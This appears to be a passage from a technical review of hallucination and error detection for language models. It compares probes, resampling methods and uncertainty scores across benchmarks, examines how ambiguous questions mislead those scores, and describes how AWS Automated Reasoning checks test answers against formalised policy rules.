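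The table gives the AUROC averaged over the four models, except in the multi-hop column, which leaves out Qwen3-8B. That model's multi-hop scores are all multiples of 1/64, which implies a test set of at most a few dozen answers.

| Method | Needs | Trivia | Multi-hop questions | Mathematics | Code | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Text | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
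| SelfCheckGPT (contradictions) | Text | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Perplexity | Token probabilities | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| Self-evaluation | Token probabilities | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Semantic entropy | Token probabilities | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| SAPLMA | Activations | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.89 |

SelfCheckGPT, which used no labelled examples, did almost as well as the probe on trivia. Every method did worse on multi-hop questions, which require the model to combine facts from several passages.

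The extra steps may not explain the whole drop, since the trivia questions came without passages. SQuAD, another dataset in the comparison, supplies a single passage. SelfCheckGPT averaged 0.65 on it, about the same as on multi-hop questions, while SAPLMA averaged 0.84. This suggests that a single passage is enough to lower SelfCheckGPT's score, while SAPLMA's falls only when the model has to combine several. The comparison is rough because SQuAD also contains questions that the passage doesn't answer.

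On mathematics, self-evaluation worked as well as the probe, but semantic entropy was close to guessing, probably because the models wrote out their working. Two solutions with the same result rarely entail each other line by line, so semantic entropy puts them in different clusters. Comparing only the final numbers would probably work better.

None of these methods did well on code, but the evidence is limited. One of the two coding tests had only 33 answers from Llama-3.2-3B, and SelfCheckGPT's score of 0.53 on it had a 95% confidence interval from 0.31 to 0.76. GPT-4o-mini also labeled the answers by reading the programs rather than running them.

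In the tool-use task, the model must pick a tool and write the exact call. SAPLMA reached 0.89 and perplexity 0.77. A fixed format leaves little freedom in phrasing, so a low token probability is more likely to reflect uncertainty about the content.

The probes had an advantage in this comparison because they were trained on answers from the same dataset as the test. The researchers also used the test data to set the direction of each score, so no score in the results is below 0.50. A useless detector that scored 0.45 by chance would appear as 0.55. Scores below about 0.60 may therefore mean nothing, particularly on the smaller datasets.

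The weak result for semantic entropy seems to be real. On TriviaQA with Qwen3-8B, OpenHalDet reports 0.715, and Ma and colleagues found 0.696 with their own code.

Access to activations doesn't guarantee a good detector. On Llama-3.2-3B, methods that read activations averaged 0.659, slightly below methods that use token probabilities (0.665) or text alone (0.661). Most of the weak activation-based methods learn from unlabelled answers or indirect signals. In Roy and colleagues' tests, however, even supervised probes did worse than the model's average token probability in all five models with 410 million or more parameters. For Qwen2.5-7B, the AUROC was 0.67 for the probe and 0.75 for token probability. These probes read only the start of each answer, while the token probabilities covered all of it.

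### Datasets that give the answer away

Hussain and Kantarcioglu argue that much of the reported progress in this field comes from flawed datasets. They tested 22 methods on six datasets with Llama-3.3-70B, and a few of the methods on 11 other models with up to 72 billion parameters.

In four of the datasets, the model's input contains a correct answer and a hallucinated one. The wrong answers may be worded differently from the right ones, and a detector can learn to spot that difference. To measure this, Hussain and Kantarcioglu built a baseline that doesn't use the model's internal state. It only counts the words a wrong answer shares with the reference answer, giving more weight to rare words. Its AUROC was 0.98 on HaluEval, a widely used dataset, 0.89 on a set of legal questions and 0.69 on TruthfulQA.

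Nobody could use this baseline in a product because it needs the correct answer, but it shows that a high score on HaluEval proves little. DRIFT scored 0.96 on HaluEval but only 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers to the same kind of question. The flaw doesn't inflate every method's score, though. SAPLMA scored only 0.54 on HaluEval, so it evidently didn't learn the shortcut.

Supervised probes did best on HaluBench, which Hussain and Kantarcioglu treat as free of this flaw. SAPLMA averaged 0.88 over the 12 models, and SelfCheckGPT averaged 0.56. Hussain and Kantarcioglu say the word-overlap baseline performs at chance on such data, but it scores 0.77 on HaluBench in their results table. Differences in wording may therefore explain part of the probes' success there too.

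The two comparisons agree fairly well where they overlap. With Llama-3.3-70B on TruthfulQA, SAPLMA scored 0.75 in PARALLAX and 0.81 in OpenHalDet, and SelfCheckGPT scored 0.56 and 0.63.

### Why the two comparisons disagree on RAGTruth

The two papers report very different results on RAGTruth, the dataset of annotated answers behind much of the evidence on grounding checks. Hussain and Kantarcioglu write that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57, which is close to guessing, although their table also contains a 0.78 and a 0.39. SAPLMA scored 0.46 in their tests and between 0.70 and 0.78 in OpenHalDet, depending on the model.

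One explanation is that a model's activations may reveal only its own mistakes. The human labels in RAGTruth belong to answers that six models wrote in 2023, so in PARALLAX, Llama-3.3-70B must have been processing answers from other models. In OpenHalDet, each model wrote new answers to the RAGTruth questions, and the detectors read the activations of the model that wrote them.

A later experiment counts against this explanation, at least for probes. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) had four open models read the original RAGTruth answers, which none of the four had written, along with the question and the documents. Probes on the models' activations reached an AUROC of 0.879 to 0.894 on the 2,700 test answers. Even the probe on the smallest model, which has 3 billion parameters, scored higher than Claude Haiku 4.5 had when judging the same answers in Răduță and colleagues'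 test (0.846), although the probe had 15,090 labelled examples to learn from.

Rathmayr and colleagues also asked each of the four models directly whether any part of the answer lacked support. The models' verdicts had an AUROC between 0.42 and 0.73, so the activations contained information that the verdicts didn't reflect.

A few shortcuts could have inflated the probes' scores. Descriptions written from records contained far more errors than the other answers, so a probe could score well just by detecting the task. But the probes also worked within each task, with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.88 on descriptions, 0.86 to 0.87 on answers to questions and 0.77 to 0.84 on summaries. Length is a more serious concern for answers to questions, where it alone gives an AUROC of 0.71. A probe could also learn to detect the style of models that make more errors, but when Rathmayr and colleagues left a model's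 answers out of the training data, the AUROC fell by only about 0.02.

A shortage of data better explains why the probes failed in PARALLAX. Hussain and Kantarcioglu used 400 RAGTruth answers for training and 100 for testing. A probe on Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 activations per layer, and DRIFT used 49,164 features. With that many inputs, a probe can easily memorise 400 training answers. Rathmayr and colleagues saw signs of memorisation even with 15,090 examples. Their probes scored 0.09 to 0.20 higher on training data than on test data until the researchers compressed the activations to 512 numbers. With only 100 test answers, luck can also move an AUROC by about 0.12 in either direction. But 400 examples were enough on HaluBench, so RAGTruth must be harder as well.

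Lack of training data can't explain the results for methods that need no training. Average token probability scored 0.52 on RAGTruth in PARALLAX, while the closely related perplexity scored 0.62 to 0.74 in OpenHalDet. The original explanation remains plausible here, because a model's token probabilities for someone else's answer reflect how predictable the text is to that model, not how uncertain the writer was. Belikova and Rykov likewise note that uncertainty scores generally need the probabilities of the model that wrote the answer, while some methods based on activations can work through a separate model. The different labels may also contribute, since people labelled the answers in PARALLAX and GPT-4o-mini labelled those in OpenHalDet.

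Operators can use a probe to check answers from a commercial model whose activations are secret, by having a small open model read the answers and probing that model's activations instead. The probe that Rathmayr and colleagues tested needs the source documents, so it is a form of grounding check. Averaging its score with that of another grounding checker, the larger LettuceDetect model, raised the AUROC from 0.864 for LettuceDetect alone to 0.924.

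### What each method costs

OpenHalDet measured the time that each method takes to process up to 100 answers from Llama-3.2-3B on one graphics processor.

| Method | Extra text the model writes per answer | Time for up to 100 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | None | 4.5 seconds |
| SAPLMA | None | 4.6 seconds |
| Stated confidence | One number | 10.9 seconds |
| Self-evaluation | One reply of about 68 tokens | 174 seconds |
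| SelfCheckGPT (contradictions) | Five more answers | 441 seconds |
| Semantic entropy | Five more answers | 444 seconds |

Resampling takes about 100 times as long as computing perplexity, and nearly all of that time is spent writing the extra answers. A live service could write them in parallel to shorten the delay, but this wouldn't reduce the total computation. The gap is larger for big models. Hussain and Kantarcioglu estimate that SelfCheckGPT with ten extra answers took about ten minutes of processor time per question on a 70-billion-parameter model, while SAPLMA took 111 milliseconds.

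Using a separate model to read the documents and the answer adds one pass over them. Rathmayr and colleagues measured 60 milliseconds for their smallest model and 198 for their largest. None of these times includes the time spent labelling the examples that a supervised probe learns from.

On these figures, resampling is hard to justify for an operator who has the token probabilities. In the earlier table, perplexity did much better than SelfCheckGPT on tool use and was within 0.04 of it on the other four tasks. With a closed model that returns only text, the choice is between resampling and the model's stated confidence, and resampling was clearly better on trivia and mathematics.

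### From small open models to the strongest ones

The open models in these comparisons date from 2025 or earlier, and none has more than 72 billion parameters. Within that range, size has no consistent effect on how well the methods detect wrong answers. OpenHalDet tested both Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B on seven of its datasets. From the smaller model to the larger, average AUROC fell from 0.70 to 0.64 for SelfCheckGPT and from 0.81 to 0.76 for SAPLMA, but rose from 0.68 to 0.71 for stated confidence and from 0.76 to 0.80 for MIND, another probe. In Hussain and Kantarcioglu's tests on TruthfulQA, SAPLMA ranged from 0.63 for a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model to 0.87 for Qwen2.5-72B, while SelfCheckGPT stayed between 0.50 and 0.57 for all 12 models.

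These trends are too mixed to extend to GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, and Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested no proprietary models. Stated confidence is the method most likely to work differently on these newer models, because it depends on how well a model can assess its own work, and small models may be poor at that.

Some of the limits don't depend on model size. Semantic entropy is zero whenever the samples agree, and the 2026 models in Kelly and colleagues' tests still got some easy questions wrong on every try.

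When errors are rarer, any detector's flags also become less reliable, because false alarms make up a larger share of them even if the detector ranks answers equally well. Rathmayr and colleagues' best probe had an F1 of 0.76 over all the RAGTruth answers, 35% of which contained a hallucination. For the two models that hallucinated least, at a rate near 10%, its F1 was only about 0.40. A model that makes fewer mistakes therefore needs a better detector for the flags to be equally useful.

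## Why ambiguous questions mislead uncertainty scores

Some checks sample several answers to the same question and treat disagreement among them as a warning sign. But if the question has two right answers, the samples may disagree even though each one is correct.

*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) uses the question "The most common type of rock in Earth's crust is?" The answer is granite for the continents and mafic rocks, such as basalt, for the ocean floor. Ten sampled answers could turn out in several ways.

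| Ten sampled answers | Are they right? | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 "granite", 5 "mafic rocks" | Yes, each on one reading | 0.69 nats |
| 10 "limestone" | No | 0 |
| 10 "granite" | Only for the continents | 0 |

A system that flags scores above 0.5 would flag the five-five split but not "limestone". It also would not flag the unanimous "granite", even if the user was asking about the ocean floor.

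### What a score can guarantee

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, work out mathematically when these scores are reliable. They compare two distributions over the possible answers. The true distribution, t, gives each correct answer its proper share, and m is the distribution of the model's own answers. The total uncertainty is their cross-entropy, which has two parts:

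CE(t, m) = H(t) + KL(t ‖ m)

H(t), the entropy of the true distribution, represents the aleatoric uncertainty and is zero if the question has only one right answer. KL(t ‖ m) = Σ t(y) ln[t(y)/m(y)] measures how far the model's answers are from the true distribution. It represents the epistemic uncertainty, which a check is supposed to detect.

If a question has one right answer, the epistemic uncertainty is −ln of the probability that the model gives that answer. High entropy then always indicates epistemic uncertainty. For example, if there are two candidate answers and the entropy is at least 0.5 nats, neither answer can have a probability above about 0.80, so the epistemic uncertainty must be at least −ln 0.80, or about 0.22 nats.

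Low entropy means that the model gives one answer nearly all the probability. This is usually a good sign, but on any single question that answer could be wrong. Tomov and colleagues use the model's average loss, which is its average epistemic uncertainty over all questions, to bound how often this can happen. The bound is weaker for a model with a higher average loss. For example, if the average loss is 0.5 and the entropy is below 0.1 nats on 80% of questions, the model must give the right answer a probability of about 0.98 or more on at least 84% of those low-entropy questions.

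Neither guarantee holds for ambiguous questions. If a model splits its answers evenly between granite and mafic rocks and both are right, its epistemic uncertainty is zero. If only granite were right, the same split would give an epistemic uncertainty of 0.69. Tomov and colleagues prove that no score calculated only from the distribution of the answers can distinguish such cases. Whatever the model's distribution, one possible truth makes its epistemic uncertainty zero and another makes it at least ln K, where K is the number of candidate answers. The check therefore needs more information, because a better formula for the same samples can't solve the problem.

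Asking several models doesn't solve the problem either. Ensemble methods pool the models' answers, calculate the entropy of the pool and subtract the average entropy of the individual models. The remainder, called mutual information, measures how much the models disagree. If one model always answers "granite" and another always answers "mafic rocks", mutual information is at its maximum for two answers, 0.69, even though the pooled answers match the truth perfectly.

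### How far detection falls

To test this, Tomov and colleagues needed ambiguous questions with a known true distribution of answers. They took 468 questions from the MAQA dataset and 2,553 from AmbigQA, and counted how often each correct answer appears with the question's keywords in English Wikipedia. For "What is the name of one princess in Frozen?", they found 188 mentions of Elsa and 91 of Anna, so the true shares are 0.67 and 0.33.

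They then tested three open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, each in a base version and a version trained to follow instructions. The results below give the chance that a method ranks two questions in the right order of epistemic uncertainty, where guessing would score 0.5. Each range covers the six model versions, except for the ensemble, which combines three models at a time.

| Method | TriviaQA (one right answer) | MAQA | AmbigQA |
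|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Highest answer probability | 0.69–0.79 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.56–0.64 |
| Probe (small neural network) | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |
| Mutual information of three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

Probes also got worse on the ambiguous questions, although the proofs don't cover them. Iterative prompting, a method designed for questions with several answers, got worse too. It shows the model its earlier answers and measures how much they change the next one, assuming they won't affect a model that has learned the subject. It scored between 0.53 and 0.66 on the ambiguous questions.

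On the most ambiguous questions, many of the uncertainty scores tended to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A model has high entropy on these questions if it knows all the right answers and low entropy if it knows only one answer. This may be why the problem grew with model size on MAQA. Between the 1-billion- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, semantic entropy's result rose from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA but fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA.

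The versions trained to follow instructions, which are closest to the models in chat products, usually gave the same answer every time, even to ambiguous questions. In chat products, unanimous answers to such questions are probably more common than even splits, so an uncertainty score would more often miss a second reading than raise a false alarm.

Despite these results, the scores may still help catch wrong answers. A model that always answers "Elsa" is never wrong, but it counts as highly uncertain here because it never mentions Anna, also a right answer. The team also chose questions that would have several right answers however precisely they were worded.

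Ambiguity is less of a problem when the task is to separate right answers from wrong ones. Staliūnaitė and colleagues trained an error predictor on six uncertainty scores and counted an answer as right if it matched any accepted answer. For Llama-3.1-8B on AmbigQA, the predictor's AUROC was 0.85 on clear questions and 0.75 on ambiguous ones.

### Comparing clarified versions of the question

One way to get the missing information is to change the question and see whether the answers change. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) takes this approach.

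1. A language model writes several clarified versions of the question, such as "in the oceanic crust" and "in the continental crust".
2. The answering model answers each version several times.
3. A language model groups the answers by meaning.
4. The check calculates the entropy of all the answers together, and then the average entropy within each version.
5. The difference between the two is the disagreement between versions, which serves as the ambiguity score.

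In symbols, H(Y) = I(Y; C) + E[H(Y | C)], where Y is the answer and C is the clarification. The first term on the right is the disagreement between versions and the second is the average disagreement within a version. With ten answers to each version of the rock question, the results might be:

| Oceanic version | Continental version | Total | Between versions | Within versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
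| 10 "mafic rocks" | 10 "granite" | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 5 of each | 5 of each | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 10 "limestone" | 10 "limestone" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The method distinguishes answers that vary because the question is ambiguous from answers that vary because the model lacks the knowledge, which semantic entropy alone can't do. But it doesn't help when the model repeats the same wrong answer to every clarified version of the question. It also depends on finding clarifications that separate the answers, and a question like the *Frozen* one may have none that preserve what the user asked.

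Hou and colleagues tested the method on 200 AmbigQA questions, with GPT-3.5 answering and GPT-4 writing the clarifications. It detected ambiguous questions with an AUROC of 0.717, compared with 0.549 for semantic entropy and 0.550 for asking the model whether the question was ambiguous. With clarifications written by AmbigQA's annotators, the AUROC rose to 0.898. This is probably close to an upper limit, because the annotators' clarifications already contain the readings that the method has to find. The main difficulty seems to be thinking of those readings. On a set of instructions with more obvious ambiguities, the AUROC was 0.813 with generated clarifications and 0.967 with the correct ones.

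Hou and colleagues also tested how well the method's total score catches wrong answers on 200 search questions. The AUROC was 0.723, against 0.638 for semantic entropy. But because this test used the total, it doesn't show whether separating the two kinds of uncertainty helps catch errors.

### Using two error predictors

Staliūnaitė and colleagues test that directly. They train one error predictor on ambiguous questions and another on clear ones, so that each can learn what a given uncertainty score means for its own kind of question. A separate model estimates the probability that the question is ambiguous, and a gating formula combines the two predictions:

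c = (1 − a) · E_clear(x) + a · E_ambiguous(x)

Here x is the set of uncertainty scores, a is the probability that the question is ambiguous, and the two E terms are the predictors' outputs. Suppose a is 0.7. If the predictor for clear questions gives a risk of 2.0 and the one for ambiguous questions gives 0.5, the combined risk is 0.3 × 2.0 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.95. If a comes from the dataset's gold labels instead of a prediction, it is either 0 or 1, so only one predictor's output is used.

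They tried this on three datasets:

- **AmbigQA**, with 10,036 questions for training and 2,002 for testing.
- **TriviaQA**, with 61,888 for training and 7,993 for testing. A Qwen model labelled the underspecified questions. The paper puts their share at about 16%, but its accuracy figures imply that nearly half of the test questions had this label.
- **NATCONFQA**, with 234 for training and 100 for testing. These are yes-or-no questions, some with conflicting evidence, such as "Were the Middle Ages the Dark Ages?"

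The prediction rejection ratio measures how well uncertainty scores rank answers by their risk of being wrong. A system discards its answers one by one, starting with the riskiest, and the ratio compares the resulting drop in errors with the drop from a perfect ranking. A random order scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. The table shows this ratio on AmbigQA with all six uncertainty scores combined. The Spectrum models are versions trained to give more varied answers, and A²Search is a model trained to recognise ambiguity.

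| Model | No ambiguity information | Predicted ambiguity | Gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.632 | 0.633 | 0.651 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.555 | 0.571 | 0.575 |
| Spectrum-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.461 | 0.462 | 0.483 |
| Spectrum-Qwen3-14B | 0.560 | 0.560 | 0.565 |
| A²Search-7B | 0.543 | 0.580 | 0.573 |

Gold labels raised the ratio by 0.019 on average and predicted labels raised it by 0.011, a little over half as much. Both gains are small, and nearly all of the gain from predicted labels comes from two of the five models. Staliūnaitė and colleagues also chose their settings on the same questions they report results for, which could by itself produce differences of this size.

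### Larger gains for single scores

The gains look much larger when the error predictors use only one uncertainty score. For Qwen3-14B with semantic entropy alone, adding predicted ambiguity raised the ratio from 0.421 to 0.513 on AmbigQA and from 0.641 to 0.759 on TriviaQA. Oddly, gold labels helped less, raising it only to 0.471 and 0.673.

Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a probability carries more information than a yes-or-no label, but it's more likely that the ambiguity predictor passes on other clues about whether the answer is wrong. According to the paper, the ambiguity predictor's inputs include the model's activations and statistics about the sampled answers, which an error predictor that receives only semantic entropy can't otherwise access. The results for iterative prompting on TriviaQA support this explanation. With semantic entropy alone, the ratio was 0.204 without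 ambiguity information, 0.196 with gold labels and 0.568 with predicted ones. Since the gold labels didn't help, the improvement can't come from knowing which questions are ambiguous.

The results on NATCONFQA are also misleading. With gold ambiguity labels, the ratio for Qwen3-14B rose from 0.499 to 0.967. But the dataset counts both "yes" and "no" as right on ambiguous questions, so the models made errors only on the other 18, and the gold label alone is almost enough to tell whether an answer is correct. With predicted labels, the ratio rose for two of the five models and fell for three.

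### How weak the ambiguity predictors are

Uncertainty scores are poor indicators of whether a question is ambiguous. For Llama-3.1-8B on AmbigQA, each of the six scores had an AUROC of 0.54 or 0.55 when used alone to detect ambiguity. The model's activations did better, at 0.71 to 0.73. The full predictors scored 0.69 to 0.73 on AmbigQA, about 0.62 on TriviaQA and 0.61 to 0.65 on NATCONFQA.

Suppose the ambiguity predictor's outputs for ambiguous and unambiguous questions follow two bell curves of equal width. With an AUROC of 0.72, a rule that sends each question to only one of the two error predictors would choose the wrong one for about a third of questions. With an AUROC of 0.62, it would do so for about four in ten. Weighting the two error predictors instead reduces the effect of these mistakes, but also makes the predictors less distinct. For example, the ambiguity predictor gave a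 probability of 0.53 to "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?", which has two defensible answers, and 0.44 to a question about the number of lines in a sonnet.

Gold ambiguity labels raise the ratio by only about 0.02 when the error predictor already has several uncertainty scores, so even a much better ambiguity predictor might not help this design catch many more wrong answers. It could still help decide when to ask the user what they meant.

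### Ambiguity that depends on the model

The dataset labels may be part of the problem. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Is a Clarification?* that whether a question is ambiguous depends partly on the model answering it. Their example is "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?", for which the answer is Sterling Holloway in the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson in the 2016 one. A model that has information about both films has two possible answers, but a model that has information about only one has no source of uncertainty. The dataset labels the question as ambiguous either way, so a detector that looks for signs of uncertainty will seem to fail on the second model.

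Tang and colleagues therefore distinguish world ambiguity, the number of correct answers a question has, from model ambiguity, the number of those answers the model has learned. They estimate model ambiguity with CircleClar, a method that needs only the text of the model's replies.

1. The model lists all the plausible answers to the question, six times over.
2. The method merges answers with the same meaning.
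3. For each candidate answer, the model writes a clarified question that should have only that answer.
4. The model answers each clarified question ten times.
5. The method keeps a candidate if it is the most common reply and makes up at least 60% of the ten.

For the snake question, a model might propose Johansson, write "Who voiced the snake in the 2016 film *The Jungle Book*?" and then answer "Scarlett Johansson" nine times out of ten, so the procedure keeps Johansson as a candidate. If two or more candidates remain, the question counts as ambiguous for that model. With three candidates, the procedure takes 39 model calls, not counting those that compare meanings.

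Tang and colleagues tested CircleClar on 100 carefully checked ambiguous questions, mostly from AmbigQA. They scored, from 0 to 100, the overlap between the answers it kept and the correct answers the model could give. With GPT-5.4-mini, CircleClar scored 74.1 and Hou and colleagues' clarification method scored 63.9. With the stronger GPT-5.5, the older method did better, scoring 77.9 to CircleClar's 68.9. The researchers had tuned the older method's threshold for each model and dataset, which gave it some advantage. Asking GPT-5.5 once to list all the plausible answers scored 68.5, so CircleClar's extra calls added only 0.4 points.

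CircleClar did best overall at predicting which questions were ambiguous for a given model, while most of the older ambiguity scores performed close to chance. But the comparison favours CircleClar. The researchers decided which answers a model knew by having it answer clarified questions repeatedly and checking whether it returned to the expected answer, which is nearly the same test CircleClar uses.

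They also found errors in AmbigQA's labels. For example, the dataset treats "What is the latest version of iPhone software?" as ambiguous because annotators had written separate versions for different years, although "latest" allows only one answer. Such errors lower the measured accuracy of any ambiguity predictor and degrade those trained on the labels, so the AUROC of about 0.7 on AmbigQA may understate what the predictors can do.

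Model ambiguity better describes the options a model is choosing between, but it leaves out what the user needs. If a user means the 1967 film and the model has information only about the 2016 one, the user gets the wrong name and CircleClar would report no ambiguity. The same happens if the model has information about both films but is missing the name of one of the actors. CircleClar also keeps a false answer if the model returns to it consistently, so it can't catch the unanimous "limestone" either.

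## Checking an answer against formal rules

Written rules determine the answers to some questions, such as whether an employee qualifies for leave or a passenger can claim a refund. An operator can translate those rules into formal logic and have a program test each answer against them. The program works out what the rules imply when several conditions apply at once, whereas a grounding check looks for passages that support a claim.

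The main commercial example is Automated Reasoning checks, part of the Bedrock language-model service from Amazon Web Services (AWS). It reports a failure as TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS when the text has several logical readings and as TOO_COMPLEX when there is too much to process in time.

### Turning a policy into rules

Bayless, Buliani and colleagues presented the method in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (2025), and An, Bayless and colleagues describe it in a later version of the paper. Nearly all of these researchers work for Amazon. The system builds the rules in four steps.

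1. It splits the policy document into passages, and a language model picks out the statements that it can express as rules.
2. For each statement, the model defines variables and writes a rule that connects them. If the rule has a syntax error, the model sees the error and tries again.
3. The system merges variables from different passages if they have similar embeddings, and then combines all the rules.
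4. People who know the policy can review the rules, with software that flags contradictions and generates test cases.

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* gives an example from a leave policy. It has three variables: whether the employee is full-time, how many months they have worked, and whether they are eligible for parental leave. One rule connects them:

isFullTime AND tenureMonths > 12 → eligibleForParentalLeave

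Each variable also has a plain-English description, which AWS calls the most important factor in accurate translation. If the description of tenureMonths omits the conversion from years to months, a model may translate "two years" as 2 instead of 24.

### Testing an answer

Suppose a full-time employee with 18 months' service asks about parental leave, and the assistant says they are eligible. A language model translates the question and answer into premises (the facts of the case) and claims (the statements to test). The premises are isFullTime = true and tenureMonths = 18, and the claim is eligibleForParentalLeave = true.

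A program called an SMT solver then looks for a case in which the rules and premises hold but the claim is false. The rule makes every full-time employee with more than 12 months' service eligible, so no such case exists and the result is VALID.

Now suppose the employee has worked there for only three months and gets the same answer. The rule says who is eligible but not who is ineligible, so the solver finds one case where the claim is true and another where it is false. The result is SATISFIABLE. To get INVALID, the policy needs a second rule, which AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy* recommends adding:

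isFullTime AND tenureMonths ≤ 12 → NOT eligibleForParentalLeave

Most people who read the first rule would assume the second, but the solver can't use the second until someone writes it down.

Suppose, as an ambiguous case, that a full-time employee joined two years ago but spent one of those years travelling. If the employee was on unpaid leave that year, it may count towards their service, for a total of 24 months. If only months at work count, the total is 12. Three language models translate the text independently, and two write 24 while the third writes 12. The answer "you are eligible" would be valid with 24 months of service and invalid with 12, so the system returns TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS.

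### The seven results

In the table, M stands for the rules, P for the premises, C for the claim, and ⊨ for "logically implies". The system only reports a result, and the application has to act on it. The actions come from AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application* and its concepts page.

| Result | Meaning | What the application should do |
|---|---|---|
| VALID | M and P ⊨ C | Show the answer and log the rules that prove it |
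| INVALID | M and P ⊨ not C | Have the model rewrite the answer using the rules it broke; block it if rewriting keeps failing |
| SATISFIABLE | M and P imply neither C nor not C | Add the missing conditions, ask the user about them, or show the answer with a warning |
| IMPOSSIBLE | M ⊨ not P: the premises contradict each other or the rules | Ask the user to resolve the contradiction; if the question makes sense, repair the rules |
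| TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS | Too few of the translations agree | Ask the user what they meant, or improve the variable descriptions |
| TOO_COMPLEX | The text or the logic exceeds the processing limits | Split the text or simplify the policy; otherwise say that the answer is unverified |
| NO_TRANSLATIONS | Some or all of the text matches no variable | Add variables if the text is relevant; otherwise use another check or show the answer unchecked |

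An answer with several claims gets several results, and AWS advises acting on the worst. But its sample code ranks NO_TRANSLATIONS as less serious than VALID, so an answer with one proven claim and one unchecked claim counts as valid overall. AWS also warns that a student's statement "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note" might pass if no variable records whether the note is fake.

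The check can also fail to run without anyone noticing. In two of Bedrock's programming interfaces, the application has to tag the text to be checked. If it doesn't, the request still succeeds and the answer goes out unchecked.

### Questions with many conditions

AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* lists large numbers of variables and arithmetic with exponents or irrational numbers among the causes of a TOO_COMPLEX result. Not every question that people would find complicated gets this result. A question with a few interacting conditions, for example, is well suited to a solver.

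An and colleagues give an example about park admission. A senior with $35.40 wants to visit in the low season, when the fee is $37.50. The 40% senior discount reduces the fee to $22.50. Adding a $10 processing fee and then 10% tax brings the total to $35.75, so a chatbot answers that the visitor can't afford admission.

But the park also sells $1 credits for 60 cents. Using them lowers the discount to 25%, which raises the price before tax to $38.125. The visitor can cover $15 of that with credits that cost $9, bringing the total with tax to $35.34. The solver found this case and returned SATISFIABLE. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 to judge the same answer, and both called it valid. Newer models may well get this right, but a solver can find the case even if a model overlooks the credits, as long as the rules include them.

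### From disagreement to a clarifying question

The system gives each translation a confidence score, the share of translations that support it. The solver compares the translations, so "more than 12 months" and "at least 13 months" count as the same when months are whole numbers. In the travelling example, the 24-month reading scores 2/3 and the 12-month reading scores 1/3. By default, all three translations must agree.

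When the result is TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS, the application receives up to two competing translations and up to two scenarios in which they differ. Here the scenarios would differ in the value of tenureMonths. The application, or a language model it calls, can turn that difference into a question such as "Were you still employed here during the year you spent travelling?" The application then uses the reply to generate a new answer and checks that answer too.

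Amazon Science's *Three challenges in machine-based reasoning* describes a similar case. A benefit requires a contract for at least 20% of full-time hours, and an employee says they spend 20% of their time at work. The application can prompt the employee to clarify whether their contract is for at least 20% of full-time hours.

An underspecified question is more likely to produce SATISFIABLE. If an employee mentions two years' service but not whether they work full-time, the models may agree on the translation, but the solver still finds one scenario where the employee is eligible and one where they aren't. The two scenarios differ in isFullTime, so the application can ask whether the employee works full-time.

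The models sometimes disagree because of the policy's variables rather than the question. If one variable is called tenureMonths and another monthsOfService, the models may choose different ones for the same fact. They may also translate "5%" as 5 or 0.05. In these cases the variables need fixing, and asking the user wouldn't help.

Ambiguity can also go undetected if all three models choose the same reading. An and colleagues' main benchmark has no category for ambiguous questions, so it doesn't show how often this happens. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) provides some evidence that the comparison works. It used five translations for each of 64 requirements related to haemodialysis, and the solver's comparisons flagged 12 requirements as having more than one reading. After the researchers used the differences to clarify the wording, none remained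 flagged. The translations had become consistent, but they could still all miss what the requirement's writer meant.

### What "99% accuracy" measures

AWS advertised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) and was still advertising up to 99% accuracy in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026). The closest figure in the researchers' paper is for what they call soundness, which is one minus the share of all decisions that wrongly approve an answer.

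An and colleagues tested the system on 563 answers to questions about policy documents, 377 of which were correct. They made most of the wrong answers by altering correct ones, for example by removing a condition. They ran each case three times, using rules that nobody had reviewed. The system wrongly approved an answer in ten of the 1,689 decisions, giving it a soundness of 99.4%.

The system approved only 14.9% of right answers, a false alarm rate of 85.1%. Its accuracy, the share of all decisions that were correct, was 42.4%. A system that never approved anything would have a soundness of 100%. In the first version of the paper, the share of right answers approved was similar, at 15.6%, according to *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026).

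| Method | Wrong answers approved, of 558 | Right answers approved, of 1,131 | Share of approvals that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks, three translations agree | 10 | 169 (14.9%) | 94.4% |
| Automated Reasoning checks, one translation | 27 | 317 (28.0%) | 92.2% |
| Model judges, three verdicts agree | 30 | 366 (32.4%) | 92.4% |
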